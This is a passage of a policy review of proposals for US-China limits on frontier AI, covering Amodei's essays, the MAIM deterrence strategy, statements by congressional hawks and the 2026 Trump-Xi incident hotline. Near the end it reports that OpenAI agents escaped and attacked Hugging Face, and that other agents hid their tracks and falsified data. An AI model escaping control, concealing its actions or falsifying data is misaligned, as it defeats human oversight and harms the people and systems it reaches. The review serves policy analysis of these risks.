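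TechRadar reports that Amodei briefly raises the idea of a global pause and calls an agreement on one "unlikely". He describes the same method of checking for a pause as for a speed limit, though the checks would matter more because of the risk of breakout.

### How China responded

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded within two days, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI, full of provisions for containing China. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, had meanwhile published his own essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

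Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, was more measured. World Journal reports that he accepted that the proposal reflected a real increase in AI risk, but also saw continued hostility towards China. He thought American companies were worried about both safety and cheaper Chinese models that were catching up quickly, so people would inevitably suspect them of wanting a slowdown for both reasons.

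The Chinese objection was to a package in which China would accept limits while the United States kept trying to stay ahead. None of these responses amounts to a refusal to negotiate, and Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks that Amodei's language made matters worse. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, he argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called authoritarian and a grave danger. He adds that such language may turn Western voters against a deal. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he acknowledges that it did not cover political leaders. He wants both countries to talk about what they stand to lose, as he thinks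 the United States and the Soviet Union did in the SALT arms talks.

Shultz reports that Amodei denies agitating for a Cold War over AI, but does not believe him. Events later in September give Amodei some support, since harsh words from an American executive did not stop Washington and Beijing from taking steps towards an incident hotline. A speed limit would require far more of both governments, so the hotline is weak evidence about whether they could agree on one.

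Beijing may also have seen less reason to slow down. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement but believe runaway progress is still a long way off. He attributes this belief partly to their limited access to computing power. Officials worried more about political deepfakes, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. If Chan is right, the export controls Amodei insists on help make the danger look remote in Beijing. Chan saw limited signs of growing concern, especially about cyberattacks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The *Qiushi* warning about human survival came two months after the essay.

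Sinha reaches a similar conclusion from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, who modelled a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei expects this to happen and wants to use export controls to prevent it. But in the model, cutting the follower's chip supply does not stop the sprint, while convincing it that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought does. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. A model this simple cannot predict what China would do, but it suggests that evidence about accidents could do more to bring about an agreement than Amodei's emphasis implies.

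### What he asked for in November

Part 2, which Amodei published on 30 November 2026, is mostly about American legislation. He restates the third step in a single clause that pairs coordination with export controls. Lifland notices how rarely international coordination comes up, and infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees, because he expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slower progress and the American lead is much shorter than that.

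According to Mowshowitz, Amodei tells people who say the United States cannot slow down because of China that the country has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that worry against the need for safety, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He had already praised the first two in June as a good start towards tighter chip controls.

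Amodei's demand for chip controls and his fear that an autocracy with the best AI would dominate the world have hardly changed since 2024. But he called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026, and by September he considered slower progress necessary. He also stopped waiting for China to lose before negotiating with it. In January he expected no agreement, partly because there was no way to enforce one, but in September he treated verification as a problem for governments to work on.

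It is unclear whether Amodei would support a pause even if China complied. Perfect verification wouldn't address his other two objections, that a pause would sacrifice AI's benefits and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to settle the matter by answering a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, about whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country. Part 2 doesn't answer that question, but Mowshowitz presumes the answer is no and thinks Amodei should, in that case, say so openly.

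Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would have American companies keep developing AI during the talks, so that failed talks would leave the United States no worse off. But his approach would give China less evidence that the United States was willing to stop.

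It is also unclear what China would gain on chips by complying. Under the 2024 bargain, it would at least have received the benefits of AI in return for giving up the contest. The accounts of the four levels do not mention easing export controls as a reward for keeping an agreement, and Part 2 would keep those controls while the two governments talked. Beijing would accept limits on its AI in exchange for matching American limits, but would still be unable to buy the chips it needs to catch up.

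## What does the Superintelligence Strategy offer in place of a treaty?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead of a treaty. The United States and China would each hold back from racing to superintelligence because each would expect the other to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction. Amodei wants a protected US lead and some way to check on China before the two countries limit AI together. MAIM requires neither at the start, because fear of sabotage could restrain a government even without trust or a signed agreement.

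### From spying to air strikes

"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its name for fully automated recursive self-improvement. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival six months behind would then lack progress that takes five years at today's pace.

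Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival government would feel threatened however such a project turned out. If the developer kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate the rival. If it lost control, the AI might endanger everyone. The rival would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, and would turn to more violent means only if milder ones failed:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival's labs are building and where.
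2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work, so that the developer may not know why its model turned out badly. The authors also put the theft of model weights at this level.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state attacks or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

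"Superintelligence Strategy" denies advocating attacks. It compares its analysis to the study of MAD, whose analysts did not want a nuclear war.

Superintelligence Strategy also doubts that any country could protect such a project. No current defence would save an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

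Superintelligence Strategy cites American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as evidence that governments consider preventive attacks. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case also shows that a government can seriously consider one and still decide to accept the threat.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither the United States nor China will fortify its AI data centres. They want American companies to protect their models from well-financed terrorist groups, but not from the best efforts of a major power's spies.

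Under MAIM, some Chinese spying on American labs is useful because it can reassure Beijing that no recursion is under way. Even the theft of a model might help, by narrowing a gap that could otherwise provoke an attack. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, by contrast, want American labs to keep China out.

Other measures would limit the damage if deterrence failed. The two governments would tell each other in advance what steps they would take to escalate, so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. Each government would develop more ways to stop a project by cyberattack, so that it had less need of missiles. Both would keep smuggled chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which might not respond to threats as rational governments would. *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions "joint off-switches" that would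 let several states shut a project down together, but it doesn't explain how these would work.

Under MAIM, the United States would have to give up on winning, though it would not have to trust China. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and lose a chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. Many competition hawks might find that harder to accept than an inspection treaty.

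### When deterrence would give way to agreed limits

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would halt AI development immediately or once a model showed a dangerous ability, such as hacking. They doubt that governments would stop at that point, because armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of secret work and carry on, which would leave any treaty "toothless". Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties not backed by a threat of force.

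Most of this is an objection to weak enforcement, so it would apply much less to a pause that both countries could inspect and were ready to enforce by sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose such a pause, and it lists pausing AI among the "high control" options it passes over in favor of more moderate measures.

Superintelligence Strategy does include inspections. The threat of sabotage would give each state leverage to demand them, and a country that wanted to keep its data centres running would have a reason to show that they were only serving customers. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. More speculatively, the paper suggests AI inspectors that would examine a facility's code and report only whether the facility was complying.

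Superintelligence Strategy says the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Its conclusion describes a future in which AI makes countries richer, trade becomes more valuable to them and relations relax. Governments might then begin a slow recursion under joint supervision, with an agreement on sharing the benefits and a very low tolerance for risk.

The paper gives a number for that tolerance. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to stay near that figure with AI. Physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, so no official could tell whether a project met the limit.

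Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his Center for AI Safety, replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Each country would rely at first on its own spies and cyber forces. Governments would later add inspections, and then agreements that they could enforce by disabling any project that broke them. They argue that governments won't hurry to develop verification without a strong reason, and that the wish to avoid sabotage would give them one.

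They expect MAIM to hold off a dash to superintelligence "for some years" until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They suggest some tools for this, such as checks on the location of chips, but they don't say how much inspection would be enough or who would decide. An official therefore couldn't tell from their account when it was safe to stop relying on sabotage, even after inspections had begun. They also don't return to the jointly supervised superintelligence described in the original paper.

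### Could either side see a dash coming?

Sabotage can stop a project only if a rival finds out about it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in a publication that Hendrycks edits, argues that both countries would be prone to errors in detecting such projects. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to observe and may matter just as much. When DeepSeek released R1, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. China would also have to watch at least a dozen labs in the United States, some spread over several sites.

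A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In one of the commentary's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. If a breakthrough could come within days, each government might attack on weak evidence because it expected the other to do the same.

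China could monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States could monitor Chinese ones. American labs have lax security and work in an open society, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. AI Frontiers concludes that American intelligence is at a serious disadvantage, although Chinese companies do reveal some information by publishing their models. A hawk could fairly complain that MAIM would restrain the United States more than China.

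Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that dropping MAIM would not make Chinese labs easier to monitor. But their main remedy is better transparency and verification, and MAIM's advantage over a treaty was that it could start without them. Oscar Delaney, in his December 2025 review of the debate for IAPS, writes that a standoff could last for years only if each side were confident that the other was complying, because otherwise both would feel pressure to defect first. MAIM would therefore probably need the verification that hawks ask for before long.

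Covert sabotage also makes the balance of power harder to judge. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger. The paper adds that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting to win. A saboteur under MAIM would often want its rival to remain unaware of the attack.

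### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney find no event in AI development that is as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to China worth fighting over. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, because sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia can't be sure which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one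 of its jets, and the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

These examples suggest that vague threats can work, although rivals may have left the power grid alone for other reasons. But both governments can recognise a blackout or a jet crossing the border, whereas a lab can hand over its research to AI gradually. In June 2026 Anthropic said that full automation was still ahead, yet by September Amodei was attributing much faster progress to recursive self-improvement. A Chinese official who read both statements would struggle to tell how close the United States was to the line.

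David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. If those projections proved wrong, they say, inspections could help governments commit to an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety. They don't specify that line, but if it were a cap on computing power, for example, the two countries would have something very close to an ordinary arms limit, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

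### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that either government would carry out the threat. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could also prevent it. The researchers fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

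Wildeford and Delaney add that China would have to consider how the United States might retaliate. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague red lines work, but if such threats work, they may also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja reject the RAND researchers' description of such threats as coercive. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also stress that a government could escalate slowly and make its position clear at each stage. They draw a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

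Sabotage might not require hundreds of strikes. Delaney points out that advanced computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, which makes it fairly easy to disrupt, though that could change. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

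Even a believable threat might not deter a determined government. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, has a formula that helps explain why. It describes a country deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I a cost it pays either way. The strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

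V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If π is 10 per cent, I is 10 and D is 1,000, in any unit, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. The same formula can be applied to a dash to superintelligence, with π as the chance of finishing before a rival sabotages the project. If the rival only wrecks the project, the country loses what it spent and perhaps a little more, so D might be 10 instead of 1,000. The threshold then falls to 190. A government that expected superintelligence to bring world dominance might well take a one-in-ten chance of success when it had so little to lose.

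The RAND researchers make much the same point in words. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. A rival could threaten a greater loss by aiming at targets unrelated to AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but that threat would be less credible and more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a country that raced anyway. That country would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, and refusing inspections and talks would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would go ahead if it expected sabotage. If they are wrong, sabotage could still slow that state down, but the two countries would by then be attacking each other.

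Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He multiplies three estimates:

- 70 per cent that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence;
- 60 per cent that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months;
- 60 per cent that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

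He treats these as largely independent, although he says China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. The figures are his own judgements, but they show how much has to go right, so someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can still expect the whole sequence to fail.

He also shows that Washington can't easily prepare for MAIM and for victory at once. A government that wanted MAIM to work would stop short of the tightest cybersecurity and try to make China more concerned about superintelligence. One that wanted to win would harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

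The RAND researchers favour the protective measures for a different reason. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that neither country faces a moment when it must strike or submit. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make those programmes and their wider societies harder to disrupt. His pledges would restrict attacks on AI but not its development, and he would also have the two countries cooperate on shared dangers such as terrorist bioweapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry.

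### The standoff in 2026

Separate proposals by Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang in 2026 for a deal with China are hard to find. The September 2025 reply seems to be the fullest account any of them has given of how deterrence might lead to agreement.

MAIM also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they don't expect an American superintelligence to threaten China's survival, they have little reason to risk sabotage, and American companies have little to fear. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. The November warning in *Qiushi* about human survival may mean this is changing. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust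 on AI development*, says Beijing still suspects that calls to slow down serve American dominance.

The two governments now have somewhere to discuss red lines. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to use detailed, continuing talks to make clear how they would respond to particular AI developments.

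Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, tell Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that they expect a disaster to bring about a deal. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers think an AI system will eventually cause an accident that kills many people, and that Trump would then meet Xi and demand that China stop. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify China's compliance does not yet exist, so they want the United States to prepare ways to enforce a deal beforehand. If the accident came soon, the two leaders would have to negotiate under great pressure, and the threat of sabotage might be the main thing keeping them to their agreement.

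## What do China hawks in Congress and the White House say they would accept?

Any AI arms limit between the United States and China would need the president's agreement, and a treaty would also need the Senate's. Yet the hawks who hold office have been much vaguer about their terms than Aschenbrenner, Amodei or Hendrycks. Prominent members of Congress insist on keeping the American lead, but it is hard to find one who has said which limits they would accept once that lead was safe. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Less than two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident hotline and continue talks on AI. In November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is keeping these agreements.

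### The lead in congressional hearings

Much of the detail in congressional hearings comes from invited witnesses, who speak for themselves or their employers. On 2 December 2025, a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee chaired by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, heard from Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor within American control. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many.

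Chhabra wanted the lead to be as large as possible, and he said the prime question for American policy was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". Neither aim defines a lead that would be enough. A senator who wanted a number would also have to choose what to count, because the estimates differ widely. Chung's estimate of ten to one covers the chips each country already holds, and it is far below Chhabra's figure for production.

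Chhabra warned against a deal in which the United States supplies its most advanced technology while Chinese officials ration exports of minerals and magnets. He thinks Beijing wants such a deal and that it would last only until China could make everything itself. A senator could accept this warning about trade and still favour a ban on AI-made bioweapons. Nine months later the chief executive of Anthropic, Chhabra's employer, proposed four levels of agreement with Beijing, so the testimony is a poor guide even to what Anthropic would accept.

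Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, opened a House subcommittee hearing on the administration's AI plan on 14 January 2026. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he said that Congress had to enact a federal framework for AI that would keep the United States the leading force in developing and deploying the technology. He was discussing domestic rules for American companies, but he would presumably be at least as strict about an agreement with Beijing.

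The same concern dominated in June. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes an 11 June hearing at which members of both parties supported keeping the US lead. Two weeks later, two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, expressed concern that China was eroding that lead. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*, covered their remarks under a headline about officials who feared China getting ahead "even a little". Someone that worried would have trouble accepting a pause, but we can't infer from this fear what they would accept if the lead were secure.

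Most of the best-known China hawks in Congress appear not to have said what terms they would accept in an AI agreement with Beijing. Clear public terms are hard to find from John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Tom Cotton, Josh Hawley, Ricketts or Ted Cruz, though some of them may have stated terms in hearings or interviews that drew little notice. This does not mean they would refuse any agreement. Congress has not had to vote on an AI agreement with China, so members have had little need to choose, and a member who names a condition gives opponents something to quote if China ever meets it.

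Their reactions to the dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September are just as hard to find. They may have thought a hotline was harmless or too minor to mention, or they may not have wanted to criticise a president of their own party six weeks before the midterm elections. Chinese negotiators could not infer from any of these explanations whether Congress would support a larger agreement.

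In November two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American AI models because they saw China's growing dominance as a threat to American economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Their concern matches a distinction Chhabra drew in his testimony between three contests: building the most capable models, getting other countries to use one's technology, and putting AI to work in the economy and the armed forces. He thought the United States could win the first and still lose the last.

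A limit on training new models would mainly affect the race to build the most advanced ones. Chinese companies could keep selling the cheap models they had already built, and Chinese factories could keep installing them. Two members of Congress who both say they want the United States to stay ahead might therefore disagree about a pause. A member who worries most about market share might oppose it even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, because American companies would lose the chance to compete with something better. Another might find it attractive because it could protect an American lead at the frontier.

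### Wider limits, from other people

Most lawmakers who ask for the broadest limits are not hawks. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction, advised him on it. Connor Leahy, who runs the group's American operations, wants the US government to treat superintelligence as a core threat to national security. He proposes an international regime in which the United States and China would monitor each other to ensure that neither pursues AI systems that improve themselves.

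Leahy comes closer than most politicians to naming what a hawk would need, since he wants both a limit on China and a way to verify it. But he has no vote in Congress, and he wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while a hawk worries most about who builds it first. They might still sign the same agreement, but they would disagree if verification proved imperfect, because Leahy would probably accept more risk of Chinese cheating to avoid an uncontrolled American system.

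In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and not wait until 2027. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Ansari's response. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the quoted passage, she sets no condition about China, so she leaves the hawks' main objection unanswered.

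John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has chosen a narrower goal. In September he was working with Democrats on legislation against the most catastrophic risks of AI, including its use to develop biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Thune has more influence than Sanders or Ansari over what reaches the Senate floor. Such a law would bind American companies without any promise from China, so hawks who voted for it would be accepting a limit on AI because they thought the danger at home was serious enough to justify it.

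Such a law could also make an agreement easier to reach. US negotiators could ask China to match a rule that American companies already followed, and officials could learn at home how to tell whether a lab was complying. But the law would be much weaker than a limit on the pace of AI research, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist can be just as good at designing its successor.

Congress could make a vague condition exact by writing it into law. A statute could specify what China would have to do, name the agency that would judge whether China had done it, and fund the tools to check. Members of Congress would then have to defend a particular standard of evidence, and they and later presidents would find it harder to raise that standard once China had met it.

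### What Trump refused

The White House opposed international rules for AI before September. At Obernolte's hearing in January, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the administration was pushing back against "global AI governance" at the United Nations and the G7. He was defending American companies against regulation by foreign governments and was not discussing a deal in which China would accept limits too. An administration can oppose UN rules and still negotiate with Beijing.

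In a series of social media posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and wrote: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He did not name any level of Chinese restraint, or any size of lead, that would change his mind.

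He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he claimed that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies. On this view, the limit on AI is whatever the president thinks necessary at the time. Chinese officials could not plan around such a limit or verify it, and the next president could drop it.

Some of Trump's allies were less opposed to companies slowing down voluntarily. David Sacks said he would support any company that decided to slow down because its unreleased models frightened it. He may have meant this as criticism as much as support, since several Republicans were questioning Altman's and Amodei's motives that week. Taken at face value, the remark is odd for someone who fears losing the race to China, because a voluntary six-month pause in training at Anthropic would shrink the American lead as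 much as one ordered by Congress. Sacks's distinction between voluntary and mandatory slowdowns makes more sense as a position on government power than as a position on China.

The administration's private doubts were more specific. The Los Angeles Times reported that senior officials disagreed in mid-September about whether to negotiate with China at all, and doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement. Hawks usually name enforcement and verification as their condition for a deal, but these officials were unnamed and raised it only as a doubt. None of them is reported to have described an inspection that would be good enough.

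Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a different reason for caution. He questioned whether China wants a deal. He agreed that the Chinese Communist Party would dislike an AI it could not control, but thought it a huge leap to conclude that Beijing saw this as an international problem needing a negotiated solution, particularly while China believed it was behind. Better inspection would not resolve this doubt, which could only be settled by offering Beijing a deal and seeing how it responds.

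One official did think Chinese concern was real. China's spy chief had just published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the party's control, and the official told the newspaper that it accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. The administration had also become more cautious at home. Over the summer it had reversed course and supported a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, similar to one China already had. But rules on releasing models don't limit how fast they are developed, so the framework does little to slow recursive self-improvement.

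### What he agreed to in September

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May, but by mid-September nothing had come of the agreement. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said the two governments were supposed to meet at least once before Xi's visit and now almost certainly would not. He thought an outcome with few or no guardrails probably suited both leaders "just fine".

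Kennedy was wrong about the meeting, but only by days. China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese and American trade negotiators had held a first session on AI during their talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry later described the session as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI.

On 25 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major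 breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trump wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not propose a slowdown either, at least in the remarks AFP reported.

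The September results fit what both men said, because neither the hotline nor the dialogue restricts anything. A hawk who rejects every limit on American AI could approve of both measures, so Trump's agreement is little evidence of what he would want in return for a real restriction. It does show that he would talk to Beijing about AI without first demanding inspections or a larger lead, though some of his officials apparently opposed doing so.

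Bessent had larger subjects in mind for later sessions. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned agreed responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who had complained of fearmongering two weeks earlier, now called the dialogue an important pathway for AI governance, though he wanted the United Nations to have the central role, which Kratsios had spent the year resisting. The two governments can set this disagreement aside while they talk only to each other, but it would return if they wanted other countries to join an agreement.

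Bessent leads for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, and both also lead the trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. As senior officials with their presidents' trust, they can make decisions that technical experts could not. But they will discuss runaway AI alongside tariffs and rare earths, so a dispute over one could easily delay progress on the others.

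### When would anyone use the hotline?

The two governments have not publicly explained how the incident channel will work, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent has said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

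The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much that leaves open. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, and OpenAI did not know they had escaped until Hugging Face told it, so the US government could not have warned China promptly. Even after OpenAI knew, officials would have had to decide whether an attack on an American company concerned China. One could argue that it did, because the agents had reached the open internet and could have gone anywhere. An official worried about secrecy might answer that a full account would show China what the unreleased model could do.

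In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents behaving in worrying ways, such as hiding their tracks and falsifying data. The two governments need to decide what counts as a serious incident. If cases like these do, the governments could be using the channel often. Until they settle on a definition, nobody outside can tell whether a country is keeping a promise to report serious incidents.

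The channel could still help someone who wants a stronger agreement later. If Washington reported an accident honestly, Beijing would have a little more reason to believe American reports, and the same would be true in reverse. A year without a Chinese alert would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, nobody had noticed, or Beijing had kept an accident quiet.

### Human control of weapons

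The United States and China had accepted one limit on military AI before Trump returned to office. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, treats the statement as a foundation for further agreements.

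Biden and Xi announced no inspections to verify their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and effective inspections would be very hard to arrange. An inspector would need to examine the systems a government uses to order a nuclear launch, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspector left.

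The statement was acceptable without verification because each country has its own reasons to comply. A government that let a machine order a nuclear attack would risk accidentally starting a war it might not survive. It might gain a faster response to a surprise attack, but that advantage would be far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. The United States could also deter China just as well if Chinese leaders had secretly broken their word, so long as American forces could still retaliate.

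On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC about a broader agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders had met the day before at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using.

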